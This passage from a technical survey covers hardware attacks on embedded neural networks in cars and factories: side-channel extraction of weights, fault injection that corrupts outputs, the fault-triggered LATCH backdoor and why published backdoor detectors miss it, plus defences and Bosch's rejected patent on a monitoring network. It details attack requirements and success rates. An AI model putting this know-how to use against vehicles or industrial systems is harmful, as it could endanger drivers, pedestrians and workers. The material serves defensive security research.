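None of these experiments measured a large trained network from the first layer to the last. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether correlation analysis could do that at all. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Jetson attack.

They simulated an attacker stronger than any real one, who sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step without any noise. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a key of AES, the standard encryption method. For networks they counted the traces needed for a copy as accurate as the original:

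| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so the difference must come mainly from depth. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. This roughly exponential growth contradicts the earlier expectation that effort rises in proportion to size. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 alone used about 2,400 GPU hours, worth more than $5,000.

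One reason is that the data vary less and less as they pass through a network. A classifier reduces thousands of pixels to a single decision. Correlation depends on variation, so if an input to a deep layer is zero in every trace, the product is zero for every candidate weight and the attacker learns nothing about that weight. Encryption, by contrast, is designed to make data look more random at every stage.

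The choice of input images therefore matters. Real photographs produced more variety in the deeper layers than random pixels, which earlier attacks had used. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so for each weight Qaiss and colleagues also picked the position where the inputs varied most. With a fixed position, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

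The other reason is rounding. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant decimal digits. If a calculator with three digits holds a running sum of 412, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 still gives 412, so the sum doesn't reveal which number was added. For a neuron's first weight, the correct value and its closest neighbour gave the same result in about a quarter of the traces. They did so in half the traces for the second weight, and in nearly all of them for late weights in a long sum.

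The sign of the weights can also be ambiguous. If all inputs of a neuron are positive, reversing the sign of every weight changes each predicted Hamming weight by exactly one, which correlation cannot detect because it ignores constant differences. In the small classifier, this sometimes inverted a whole output class, which the attacker could correct with a few labelled images per class.

All of these results were without noise. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues repeated the Jetson experiment in simulation and adjusted the noise until the success rate matched the physical one. This noise level was about a hundred times the one at which 400,000 traces had still produced a working copy of the small classifier. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 with 12.24 million traces and recovered 33.9% of the weights exactly in the first layer and 1.7% in the second.

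The physical experiment looked more successful partly because its network had random weights instead of trained ones. Each guess also started from the correct earlier weights, so mistakes could not accumulate. With both conditions in place, the simulation recovered 86% of the first layer and 76% of the second.

This result may not apply to vehicle and factory hardware, because the noise level comes from one measurement setup on a fast graphics processor. Batina's group needed only about 50,000 traces on a slow microcontroller, and a motor controller with 1,400 parameters in a few layers is closer to that case than to ResNet-18. Cars and factories also mostly use 8-bit integers, which Qaiss and colleagues did not test. Integer sums are exact, so rounding hides nothing, and each weight has only 256 possible values. The lack of variation in deep layers would still be an obstacle for an attacker.

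### Why an approximate copy is easier

Even 150,000 noise-free traces, thirty times as many as a working copy needed, were not enough to recover every weight of the small classifier exactly. A network with many slightly wrong weights can still give nearly the same answers as the original, unlike an encryption key, which is useless if one bit is wrong.

Rounding helps the attacker because a wrong weight does little damage if it almost always leads to the same sum as the correct one. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums matched the originals again within a few steps. ReLU removes further errors by turning all negative sums into zero. In VGG-11, many weights in one of the last layers could not be recovered because their inputs were always zero, so they also had no effect on the output.

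The approximate copies could also be used to prepare further attacks. Images altered slightly to fool the 5,000-trace copy of the small classifier fooled the original about as often as images designed on the original. Coqueret and colleagues found that, with the two standard methods they tried first, more than 95% of the altered images that fooled their copies also fooled the original models.

An attacker who recovers only some of the layers can keep those, start the others from scratch and train the network on their own images. The more layers Qaiss and colleagues kept, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original network's accuracy. Even a partial extraction therefore harms a carmaker whose main investment is its labelled recordings.

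### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret number into random parts so that the measurements no longer depend directly on the secret. To multiply the weight 3 by the input 4, the chip might draw the random number 7 and split 3 into 7 and −4. It calculates 7 × 4 = 28 and −4 × 4 = −16 separately, and the two results add up to 12. The chip splits the weight differently in the next run. An attacker learns nothing about the weight from either part alone, so they have to combine the leakage from both, which takes many more traces.

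This doubles the number of multiplications. The neural controller for Beckhoff's levitating carrier, which already needed more than half of the time available for each step, would then miss its deadline. The method also needs many random numbers. If the pedestrian detector used one fresh random byte per weight for each image, it would need 112 million bytes a second at ten images a second. ReLU is also harder to compute, because the chip has to determine whether a sum is negative without ever combining the two parts.

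Batina and colleagues recommended masking in 2019 and warned that it could slow a network substantially, but they did not measure the slowdown. A designer therefore has to measure it on the intended chip, and could limit it by masking only the first layers. An attacker who does not know the weights of those layers cannot calculate the inputs of the layers that follow.

Shuffling often adds less overhead. The chip performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order each time, so a given weight is processed at a random moment in each trace. If there are 32 equally likely moments, the correlation at any one of them falls to about 1/32 of its original value. The number of traces needed rises about a thousandfold, because it grows with the inverse square of the correlation. An attacker who adds up the leakage over all 32 moments can reduce that factor to around 32. Shuffling also changes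 the intermediate values of the running sum, because each run adds the products in a different order.

With 8-bit weights, shuffling the order of the calculations does not change the result. The main drawback is slower execution on accelerators built to read weights from memory in a fixed sequence. Coqueret and colleagues also suggest shuffling the neurons to defend against their own attack, though they have not tested this. Their search works only if the attacker knows which neuron produced which part of the trace.

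Many neurons add a constant, the bias, at the end of the sum. Horvath and colleagues propose starting the sum with the bias instead, which adds almost no overhead. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. The measure does not work for the 8-bit networks they examined, because those store the bias in a different number format from the running sum.

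### Skipping calculations at random

A network usually still works if it ignores some of its input. Ding and colleagues used this in 2025 for MACPruning, a defence meant to protect the weights while reducing the amount of calculation. Before deployment, the developer sorts the pixels of the input image into important and unimportant ones. In every run, the first layer processes all the important pixels and randomly skips some of the others. The attacker therefore doesn't know when a particular weight is in use or which products the running sum contains. According to the original analysis, the number of traces needed for an attack rises exponentially.

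*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, January 2026) showed how to get around this defence. The program checks whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. Depending on the result, it runs different instructions, which take different lengths of time and leave recognisable patterns in the trace. The attackers identified these patterns, extracted the parts of the trace belonging to important pixels and joined them together. The result looked like a trace of an unprotected network, so ordinary correlation analysis worked again.

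Casalino and colleagues attacked Ding and colleagues' defence on a small network running on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They targeted the first eight weights of each neuron and recovered 96% of the important ones. They wrote their own version of the defence from the published description because the original program had not been released. A more careful version might leave less obvious patterns, but Casalino and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, because the defence treats pixels differently according to their importance. They outline how an attacker could exploit that difference even in a program without branches that depend on importance.

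### Finished accelerators and NXP's randomised sums

Protecting an accelerator already on the market, such as Google's Edge TPU, is harder than planning protection from the start, because the device maker can change the inputs to the multiplier circuits but not the circuits themselves. One option is to mask the inputs. The main processor splits an image x into x − r and r, where r is random, sends both through the same layer and adds the results. This gives the correct output for any layer that only multiplies and adds, and the attacker no longer knows the numbers that the weights are multiplied by.

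This method requires two passes per layer, plus a return to the main processor after each one, because ReLU doesn't give the right result on separate parts. Accelerators of this type also round their results to 8 bits, so the two parts would not always add up exactly. Because of these drawbacks, a manufacturer might protect only the first layer this way.

The chip maker NXP, which supplies many of the controllers in cars, filed US patent application 2024/0004998 on randomising the weighted sums. The effectiveness of such a measure depends on how the chip randomises the sums and which leakage model fits the hardware.

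A chip can negate a neuron's whole sum whenever a random bit is 1 and correct the sign at the end. This adds very little time. But in a 32-bit register, 3 has two set bits and −3 has 31, and an attacker might use such a large difference to recognise the negated runs in the traces and separate them from the others. Negation is even weaker if the chip leaks the Hamming distance between the old and new sums. Negating a floating-point number changes only its sign bit, and as Qaiss and colleagues point out, this change cancels when both sums are negated.

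Alternatively, the chip could start each sum at a random 32-bit number and subtract it at the end. The attacker could then learn nothing about the weights from the Hamming weight of the running sum. This requires one random number and one subtraction per neuron. The Hamming distance would still leak some information, because the number of bits that change depends on the product the chip has just added. If that product is zero, no bits change. The product itself can also leak if the chip stores it before adding it to the sum.

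## Changing a network's output with injected faults

Fault injection changes the network's calculation, unlike measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic field. The voltage glitch against Autopilot disturbed a check at start-up, but an attacker can also cause a similar disturbance while the chip is running the network. The attacker then usually wants the network to give a wrong answer, such as missing a pedestrian.

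An injected fault can make the processor skip an instruction. It can also change a stored weight, so the network calculates every later answer with the wrong number. If the fault changes only an intermediate value, such as the output of one neuron, the effect normally disappears with the next image.

### Skipping one instruction

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic pulses and a laser to make an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller skip single instructions. The chip ran a small 8-bit network with 70,914 parameters that sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories. Without faults, the network classified 77% of the test images correctly.

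The first layer applies 32 filters to the image in a loop. If the processor skips the instruction that jumps back to the start of the loop, the remaining filters never run. In simulation, leaving out almost half the filters made little difference. But when the loop ended after only the first filters, the network repeated its answer to the previous image, because that image's results were still in memory. A face recognition system with this weakness could admit a stranger directly after an authorised person. Clearing the memory between images prevents this.

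Faults in the bias reduced accuracy more than faults in the activation function. Corrupting the bias of one neuron lowered accuracy to between 26% and 56%, and one such fault made the network classify about half the images as "T-shirt". When faults stopped ReLU from replacing a negative sum with zero, accuracy fell only to 74% with the laser and 61% with electromagnetic pulses.

### Why the number format matters

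A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a number e, and 23 fraction bits m. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m.

For the weight 0.5, the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷. In an 8-bit integer, no single flip can change the value by more than 128 steps. With a scale of 0.01, the weight 0.5 is stored as 50, and flipping the sign bit changes it to 50 − 128 = −78, which represents a weight of −0.78.

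| Format | Flipped bit | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| 8-bit integer | Sign bit | 0.5 | −0.78 |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 0.5 | 0.51 |

A weight of 10³⁸ dominates the neuron's sum, and values in the next layers soon exceed the largest number the format can represent. If all eight exponent bits become 1, the weight usually becomes NaN ("not a number"), and so does any sum that includes it.

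In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared the formats experimentally. They loaded the weights of four image classifiers into a memory chip in sections of up to 4 megabytes, disturbed the chip with one electromagnetic pulse per section, and ran the damaged networks on a separate graphics processor. The pulses changed 6 to 7.5% of the bits in every format, so differences in accuracy came mainly from the format.

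With floating-point weights, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in nearly every case. Integer weights did better, but the result depended heavily on which part of the network the pulse hit. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 8-bit networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| 8-bit network | No fault | Fault in first section | Fault in middle section | Fault in last section |
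|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

Breier and colleagues recommend 8-bit integers as the best compromise. However, VGG-11 survived faults in the middle largely because one of its layers occupies about 98 megabytes, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. The pedestrian detector described earlier is about as large as ResNet-18, which became useless wherever the pulse hit it.

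An attacker who can choose individual bits needs far fewer changes. Breier and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 13 well-chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of networks with integer weights to almost zero. The integer format limits the damage from each flip, but an attacker can still find the most harmful ones.

### Faults on commercial accelerators

*Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Bhasin, Jap and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. The attackers knew the network but not how the chip executes it. The network recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images.

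The researchers first made 10 million injections to find conditions that produced wrong answers. They then repeated successful faults 100 times. The network misclassified the image in 21% of these repetitions, the fault had no effect in 47%, and the system reported an error in 32%. The often-quoted 21% is therefore the success rate for faults already found through a long search. In one type of fault, values in a layer rose from around −2 to more than 2,000.

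A follow-up study by Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, used larger networks trained on ImageNet and only one pulse per trial. At a sensitive spot on the chip, 18 to 31% of the pulses reduced accuracy from more than 70% to below 5%. The accelerator then kept returning wrong answers, without an error message, until the researchers reloaded the model. In 12 of the 22 such cases they recorded in detail, the network gave the same answer for every image.

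Pulses could also have this effect while the accelerator was idle with a model loaded, so checking the weights only when the device starts is not enough. If this happened to a pedestrian detector and the model was not reloaded, the fault would affect every image for the rest of the journey.

These networks classified whole images, whereas a car has to find objects within them. *From Glitches to Leaks*, a 2026 conference presentation announced by ICMC, comes closer to that task. It describes thousands of trials that injected faults into a commercial accelerator. The accelerator reported objects that were not there and missed real ones, with high confidence, while the device continued to operate normally. The attack used electromagnetic measurements to recognise the stages of the calculation and time the faults. The published abstract gives neither the name of the chip nor the success rate,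 so it does not show how easy the attack would be to repeat on an automotive chip.

Jasper van Woudenberg and Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight describe the same kinds of errors in a session announced by Cyberedio. They also demonstrate how AI agents can automate the attack, which could save an attacker much of the slow search for effective faults.

### LATCH: a backdoor that needs a fault

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into a network that appears only with a particular trigger, usually a pattern in the input such as a sticker on a road sign. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called LATCH, in which a physical fault provides the trigger. In the attack's least detectable form, the fault corrupts one byte inside the network and the input image stays unchanged.

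The attacker needs access to the model before delivery, for example through a supplier of training data or software tools, and an identical chip to practise on. The attack then has three stages:

1. On the practice chip, the attacker finds a fault that repeatedly changes one intermediate value in the same way, for instance to 127, the highest value of a signed 8-bit integer.
2. The attacker teaches the network to give a chosen answer whenever that value appears. This can happen during training, by inserting the value into some of the examples and changing their labels. It can also happen afterwards, by editing the finished weights.
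3. Once the device is in use, the attacker injects the fault and gets the chosen answer.

Secure boot does not prevent this if the manufacturer has unknowingly signed the manipulated model. A checksum on the weights does not help either if the manufacturer calculated it after the manipulation, because the fault leaves the weights unchanged.

Hommes and colleagues tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with MNIST and with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Without a fault, the manipulated networks were about as accurate as unmanipulated ones. Electromagnetic pulses produced the required change in 5.8 to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the target, and voltage glitches did so in 32.2 to 100%. Whenever the change occurred in these tests, the backdoor worked. The same kind of fault did not reduce the accuracy of an unmanipulated network.

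A low success rate is only a small obstacle, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 5.8%, an attacker has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. However, some failed attempts restart the chip, which an operator might notice.

The researchers then tried four published methods of finding backdoors:

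- Neural Cleanse calculates the smallest change to an image that would force each possible answer. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor.
- STRIP mixes an incoming image with other images. If the answer hardly varies, a trigger is probably forcing it.
- Activation Clustering sorts the network's internal responses to a set of examples and looks for a suspicious group.
- ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for one that forces a particular answer.

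| Method | Trigger in the input image | Trigger in the first layer's output | Trigger in the second layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Found on both tasks | Found on both tasks | Missed on both tasks |
| STRIP | Found on both tasks | Missed on both tasks | Missed on both tasks |
| Activation Clustering | Found on both tasks | Found on MNIST only | Found on MNIST only |
| ABS | Found on MNIST only | Found on MNIST only | Missed on both tasks |

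Neural Cleanse can find a trigger in the first layer because changing the image can still produce a similar value there. In deeper layers, no small change to the image may be able to do this. STRIP examines incoming images, but with LATCH the image contains nothing unusual.

The researchers also adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during the test. The adapted version detected the backdoor almost every time but wrongly rejected nearly all the inputs it tested. A tester would also need to know in advance which fault the attacker had chosen. Hommes and colleagues believe that a better adaptation is possible but have not developed one.

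Their other defence detects faults by having the chip perform a calculation twice, disguising the numbers with a different random value each time, and compare the results. To multiply 3 by 4, for example, it might calculate (3 + 7) × 4 − 7 × 4 = 12 and then (3 + 2) × 4 − 2 × 4 = 12. If a fault changes one result, the two no longer match.

The researchers tested this principle on the step that copies the input image into memory. In 500 attempts, 21.4% of the pulses set off the alarm and none triggered the backdoor. The defence relies on a fault affecting only one of the two calculations. Two matching faults in quick succession could defeat it, although the pulse generator in this test could not recharge fast enough to produce them.

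The protection needs ten instructions instead of one for each of the multiplications that make up most of a network. Hommes and colleagues expect it to slow the whole network roughly tenfold. A pedestrian detector that normally processes ten images a second would then process about one.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest general defence is to run the network twice and compare the answers. Three runs also allow a majority vote. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tesla's driving computers use two units in this way. Repeating the calculation on a single processor is cheaper but takes twice as long. Like masking, it would be too slow for the levitating carrier's neural controller. A second run also doesn't reveal a changed weight if both runs read it from the same memory.

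A smaller second network can check the first one instead, an idea that returns in Bosch's patent application on detecting physical attacks.

#### Checks on intermediate values

For a range check, the developer records the smallest and largest output of each layer before delivery. The controller later raises an alarm if a value lies clearly outside that range. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a version with a margin of 10%, so if a layer's outputs normally reach 12, a value above 13.2 would trigger the alarm. This check would catch the values above 2,000 on Intel's accelerator. In simulation, Gaine and colleagues restored their network's original accuracy after faults in the bias by resetting excessive values.

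A range check needs only two comparisons per value, but it misses wrong values that fall within the expected range. The 127 in LATCH is a valid 8-bit number, and the check would miss it if other values in the same layer were often close to 127.

Ahmadi and colleagues check the activation function more precisely by calculating backwards from its result. The sigmoid function, for example, turns x into y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so y/(1 − y) must equal eˣ. In their simulations with random faults, the method detected more than 90% of errors in most cases.

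The check reportedly added less than 1% to the running time of sigmoid on a microcontroller, but only compared with an unusually slow implementation that took 9.9 million clock cycles. In a complete network on a graphics processor, it raised the time per answer by 56%, from 0.294 to 0.458 milliseconds. For ReLU, the time for the whole network rose by about 11%, although the function itself took twice as long on the microcontroller.

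#### Checksums and error correction

A checksum is a short number calculated from a group of weights. The controller recalculates it from time to time, and a different result means that a weight has changed. Breier and colleagues cite a method called RADAR, which stores two bits per group. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks and needed about 1% more computing time and 5.6 kilobytes of memory, which many controllers can spare.

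An error-correcting code can also repair the weights, but only up to a certain number of flipped bits per group. Random faults usually spread across many groups, but an attacker who knows the grouping can concentrate the flips in one of them. If the code can repair four errors per group, five flips in the same group are enough to exceed its limit.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use a secret key to group the weights. They store the correction data in the least important bits of other weights, so the model needs no extra memory. After 500 chosen bit flips, an 8-bit ResNet-18 classified only 10.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is no better than guessing. The correction restored its accuracy to 94.9%. A circuit that only detects changed weights would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator.

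These results assume that the faults hit the protected weights but not the weights that hold the correction data. Software that flips chosen bits might do that, but an electromagnetic pulse that damages several megabytes at once would probably damage both.

Checking stored weights also requires access to them, and Intel's software cannot read them back from the Neural Compute Stick 2. Kučerák and colleagues suggest sending the stick known test images at intervals and reloading the model if an answer is wrong. This works on any accelerator, but it can miss a fault that affects only other images or lasts for a single inference.

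#### Sensors on the chip

A glitch sensor measures disturbances in the supply voltage, the clock signal or the electromagnetic field. It needs no information about the network, so it could also detect the fault in LATCH. Northeastern University's *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* describes the first manufactured accelerator chip with built-in detection of fault attacks. A device maker cannot add such a sensor to a finished chip, and a sensitive one may react to ordinary electrical interference in a car or factory.

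Any alarm makes the controller switch to its backup function, so an attacker who sets off the alarm repeatedly can keep the network out of use, even if they cannot choose its output.

### Random faults and deliberate ones

Car and machine makers already deal with hardware faults, because radiation, ageing and electrical interference can flip bits without an attacker. Kučerák and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, and IEC 61508, its general industrial counterpart, require manufacturers to know how their hardware can fail and to keep the remaining risk low enough for the hardware's task.

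If two units fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a trillion. An attacker can disturb both units on purpose, so the failures are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't hold.

Location also matters. When Kučerák and colleagues aimed pulses at 2,750 random positions before the network ran, only three caused a lasting collapse. At the sensitive spot, pulses at the same stage did so in 18 to 29% of trials. An average over random positions would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who has mapped the accelerator.

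Safety mechanisms are still useful against attackers. A watchdog that restarts an unresponsive accelerator works whatever the cause, and so does a comparison between two separate chips. But a detection rate measured with random faults is not evidence of protection against faults an attacker chooses. The simulations for MAED, for example, mostly selected the faulty bits at random.

### Physical access and small test tasks

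Nearly all the physical experiments described here required equipment close to the chip, and some required opening the housing. Breier and Hou wrote in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* (2022) that injection devices often cost less than $1,000. Gaine's group estimated that a complete electromagnetic test bench costs about €30,000 and a laser bench €100,000.

Fault injection suits attacks in which the device has to appear to work normally, such as when a thief wants to pass driver recognition or a saboteur wants an inspection camera to accept defective parts. Someone who only wants to disable a pedestrian detector could more easily cut the camera cable. Injecting faults into a moving car's computer would require hidden equipment next to it.

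Unlike most fault attacks, Rowhammer does not require physical access. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attacker must be able to run software on the device, and the memory must be susceptible.

The small test tasks are a greater limitation for LATCH than for attacks that only disrupt a network's output. Faults have made networks trained on ImageNet fail, and the 2026 accelerator test affected object detection. LATCH requires one particular value to change in a predictable way, which has been shown only for ten-class tasks on microcontrollers that largely execute one instruction after another. The LATCH experiments also used signals added to the program to time the fault. An attacker would have to work out the timing from side-channel measurements.

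A large accelerator performs many multiplications at once, which makes it harder to corrupt a single value. Kučerák's group could not target individual layers on Intel's accelerator because their timing was accurate only to milliseconds. LATCH is therefore a more immediate concern for a small factory sensor with a microcontroller than for a car's main camera computer.

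## Bosch's application on detecting physical attacks, and why the examiner rejected it

A controller can detect some injected faults by using a second, smaller neural network to monitor the main network's intermediate results. Bosch applied for a US patent on this idea on 5 December 2023 (application 18/529,714, "Method for Protecting an Embedded Machine Learning Model"), naming Benjamin Hettwer and Christoph Schorn as inventors. In January 2026 the examiner rejected every claim, mainly because Schorn had already published the mechanism in 2020.

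### How the monitor works

Networks that recognise images mostly consist of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Bosch's method sums each feature map into a single value. The values from the monitored layers form a list, the activation vector, which the smaller network uses to detect whether an attack is taking place.

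Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four numbers each, and a fault flips one bit of the 2 in the first map:

| | First map | Sum | Second map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 4 |
| High bit flipped | 1, 0, 66, 1 | 68 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Lowest bit flipped | 1, 0, 3, 1 | 5 | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 4 |

The activation vector changes from (4, 4) to (68, 4) or (5, 4). To show how unusual a sum f is, Schorn's 2020 paper subtracts its average μ over normal images and divides by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much it usually varies:

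z = (f − μ) / σ.

If the first map's sum averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, z is −0.5 without a fault and 31.5 with the high bit flipped. With the lowest bit flipped, z is 0, so the faulty sum is closer to the average than the correct one. The monitor could still detect such a fault in later layers if the error grows there.

### The 2020 paper

The paper introduced FACER (feature activation consistency checker). Gauerhof and Schorn wrote the paper at Bosch Research, and Gauerhof reprinted it in full in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024).

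FACER monitored three image classifiers with about 600,000 weights each. For every image, it received 5,704 or 5,794 values, depending on the classifier, and passed them through two layers of 64 neurons to a single output neuron, which rated the likelihood of an anomaly from 0 to 1. The classifiers needed no retraining. A developer can train separate sets of FACER weights for noise, unknown objects and hardware faults, and apply each set to the same activation vector.

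FACER has only 129 neurons, but connecting 5,704 inputs to 64 neurons takes 365,056 weights. The complete checker therefore has about 369,000 weights, more than half as many as the network it monitors. With 8-bit weights, it would need about 370 kilobytes, which is little for a driving computer but a lot for a microcontroller.

The calculation itself takes little compute because the checker uses each weight once per image, while a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions. *Hardwareunterstütztes Machine Learning für hochautomatisiertes Fahren* (Schorn, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2020) describes a Bosch pedestrian detector with 748,000 weights that needs 6 billion multiplications per image. A checker with 369,000 weights would increase the number of multiplications by less than 0.01%, and would also need additions to compute the sums.

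Schorn and Gauerhof tested FACER on eight kinds of image distortion, including blur, low contrast and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. Its score was how often it rated a randomly chosen distorted image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

FACER was almost perfect when trained on the same distortion, at the same severity, as in the test. Training on mild distortions also worked well for severe ones, and training on several kinds helped it recognise kinds that were not in its training data. It detected objects from unfamiliar classes about as well as the best other methods.

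The score does not measure how many false alarms the monitor would raise in a car. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejected 1% of normal images would raise 360 false alarms an hour. The tests used equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, but attacks on cars are extremely rare, so nearly all the alarms in ordinary driving would be false.

The FACER paper includes no tests of hardware faults and refers instead to a 2018 paper by Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, *Efficient On-Line Error Detection and Mitigation for Deep Neural Network Accelerators*. Bosch's project report describes how the team simulated random bit flips in individual neurons and trained the checker to distinguish critical errors from harmless ones. Those experiments simulated accidental faults rather than an attack with a pulse generator.

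### Which injected faults it would detect

This kind of monitor should easily detect the faults that produced extreme values on Intel's accelerator. It should also detect many faults that permanently damage the weights, because the sums would then be unusual for every image.

The monitor could miss the skipped instruction that made a microcontroller repeat its answer to the previous image, because the values left in memory came from a genuine image and most of the sums would look normal. LATCH, a backdoor triggered by a fault, would also be difficult to detect. Changing one value to 127 may barely affect the sum of a large feature map, and the manipulated network may then behave much as it does for a genuine image of the chosen class. The detection methods tested in the LATCH paper did not include a monitor like FACER.

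The controller also needs access to the intermediate results. Schorn and colleagues merged some layers on their own accelerator to reduce memory transfers, and a monitor can't read values the chip no longer writes to memory. The accelerator in such a design would have to calculate the sums itself.

The same Bosch project developed a more exact check for the multiplications. It adds one filter to each layer, whose weights are the sums of the corresponding weights in all the other filters. If the input is 4 and two filters have the weights 3 and 5, their outputs are 12 and 20. The extra filter has the weight 8, so its output is 32, which must equal the sum of the other two. If a fault changes the 20 to 21, the sum becomes 33 and no longer matches.

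This check needs no training and detects even a small error, as long as the chip compares the sums before rounding them. In a typical network that labels every pixel in a street scene, the check added less than 3% to the multiplications and additions. It would miss a value that changes after the comparison but before the next layer reads it, or a faulty input that all the filters share. Schorn and colleagues recommend calculating the check values on a separate unit, so that one fault does not affect both results. The same advice applies to a monitoring network, because a fault could suppress its alarm.

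A manufacturer can also check the weights directly, as with SANAI, which hides correction data in other weights. Rahaman and colleagues point out that their checking circuit is the same size for any network. Bosch's monitor has to learn what is normal for each new network, including after an update to the pedestrian detector. Unlike a weight check, it can react to faults in the calculation that leave the stored weights intact.

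### Claim 1 and novelty

The Chinese counterpart of the application shows how broadly Bosch first described the invention. A library catalogue lists it under Hetwell and Schorn (2024), *Method for protecting embedded machine learning model*, with Hettwer's name misspelled. The abstract has only three steps: obtain a monitoring input from an intermediate result, evaluate it, and use the evaluation to detect a physical attack. The abstract doesn't mention a sum or a second network.

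The US examiner first rejected the claims on 17 July 2025. On 20 October Bosch cancelled claims 3 and 4 and amended claim 1 and ten others. It added details to claim 1, apparently including the content of the cancelled claims. Prosecution Insights' *Method for Protecting an Embedded Machine Learning Model* reproduces the final rejection of 27 January 2026, in which the examiner compared the amended claim with FACER:

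| Element of claim 1 | What the examiner found in FACER |
|---|---|
| An embedded neural network | A deep neural network for uses such as autonomous vehicles |
| A monitoring input based on the output of an intermediate layer | The outputs of the network's layers |
| An activation vector obtained by reducing that output to fewer numbers | One sum for each feature map |
| A further machine learning model with fewer neurons, which evaluates the vector | A checker with two layers of 64 neurons |
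| Detection of at least one physical attack | Detection of anomalies, including random bit flips in the hardware |

The examiner found every element of claim 1 in FACER, so the claim was not new. The details Bosch had added did not help, because FACER described them too.

Bosch argued that FACER did not obtain its activation vector by dimensional reduction, which means replacing many numbers with fewer. The examiner cited Bosch's own description of the invention, whose example of dimensional reduction is adding up all the values in each feature map. FACER does the same and describes it in almost identical words.

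The comparison is less convincing on the physical attack. FACER states that high-energy particles can flip bits. The examiner added in brackets that an electromagnetic pulse would be an example, but the paper does not make that connection. It does mention attackers who corrupt computation, but its remark about physical attacks is in a passage on manipulated inputs.

Bosch could have argued that a particle strike is an accident and not an attack, but in the final rejection the examiner responds only to the argument about dimensional reduction. The accident argument might also have failed, because a monitor that reacts to flipped bits does so whatever caused them. Even if it had succeeded, the examiner could still have called it obvious to use a detector of accidental bit flips against deliberate ones.

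### How an inventor's own paper became prior art

The inventor, Christoph Schorn, is almost certainly the Christoph Schorn who co-wrote FACER. The paper gives his employer as Bosch Research, and Trea's *Christoph Schorn* lists the application under a Bosch inventor of that name. Patent Leaderboard's *Christoph Schorn* also shows a Bosch patent from March 2025 that he shares with Lydia Gauerhof, his co-author on FACER.

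Once a paper has described an idea, anyone can learn it, and a later patent would restrict something the public already had. So it generally doesn't matter who wrote the paper.

The United States lets inventors file for a patent up to a year after publishing their work, but Bosch filed too late to benefit. FACER appeared in 2020, and Bosch filed its US application in December 2023. The application's publication in China and the US in June 2024 suggests a first filing elsewhere 18 months earlier, in December 2022, but even that would have been at least 23 months after FACER appeared. European patent law has no general grace period of this kind, so a company that wants protection there has to file before its researchers present their work.

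Besides FACER, the 2018 paper was also an obstacle to the application. Bosch's project report of October 2020 describes the summed feature maps and the small checking network, and credits both to that paper. The paper also deals directly with hardware faults, and the examiner could probably have based much of the rejection on it alone.

### The dependent claims and obviousness

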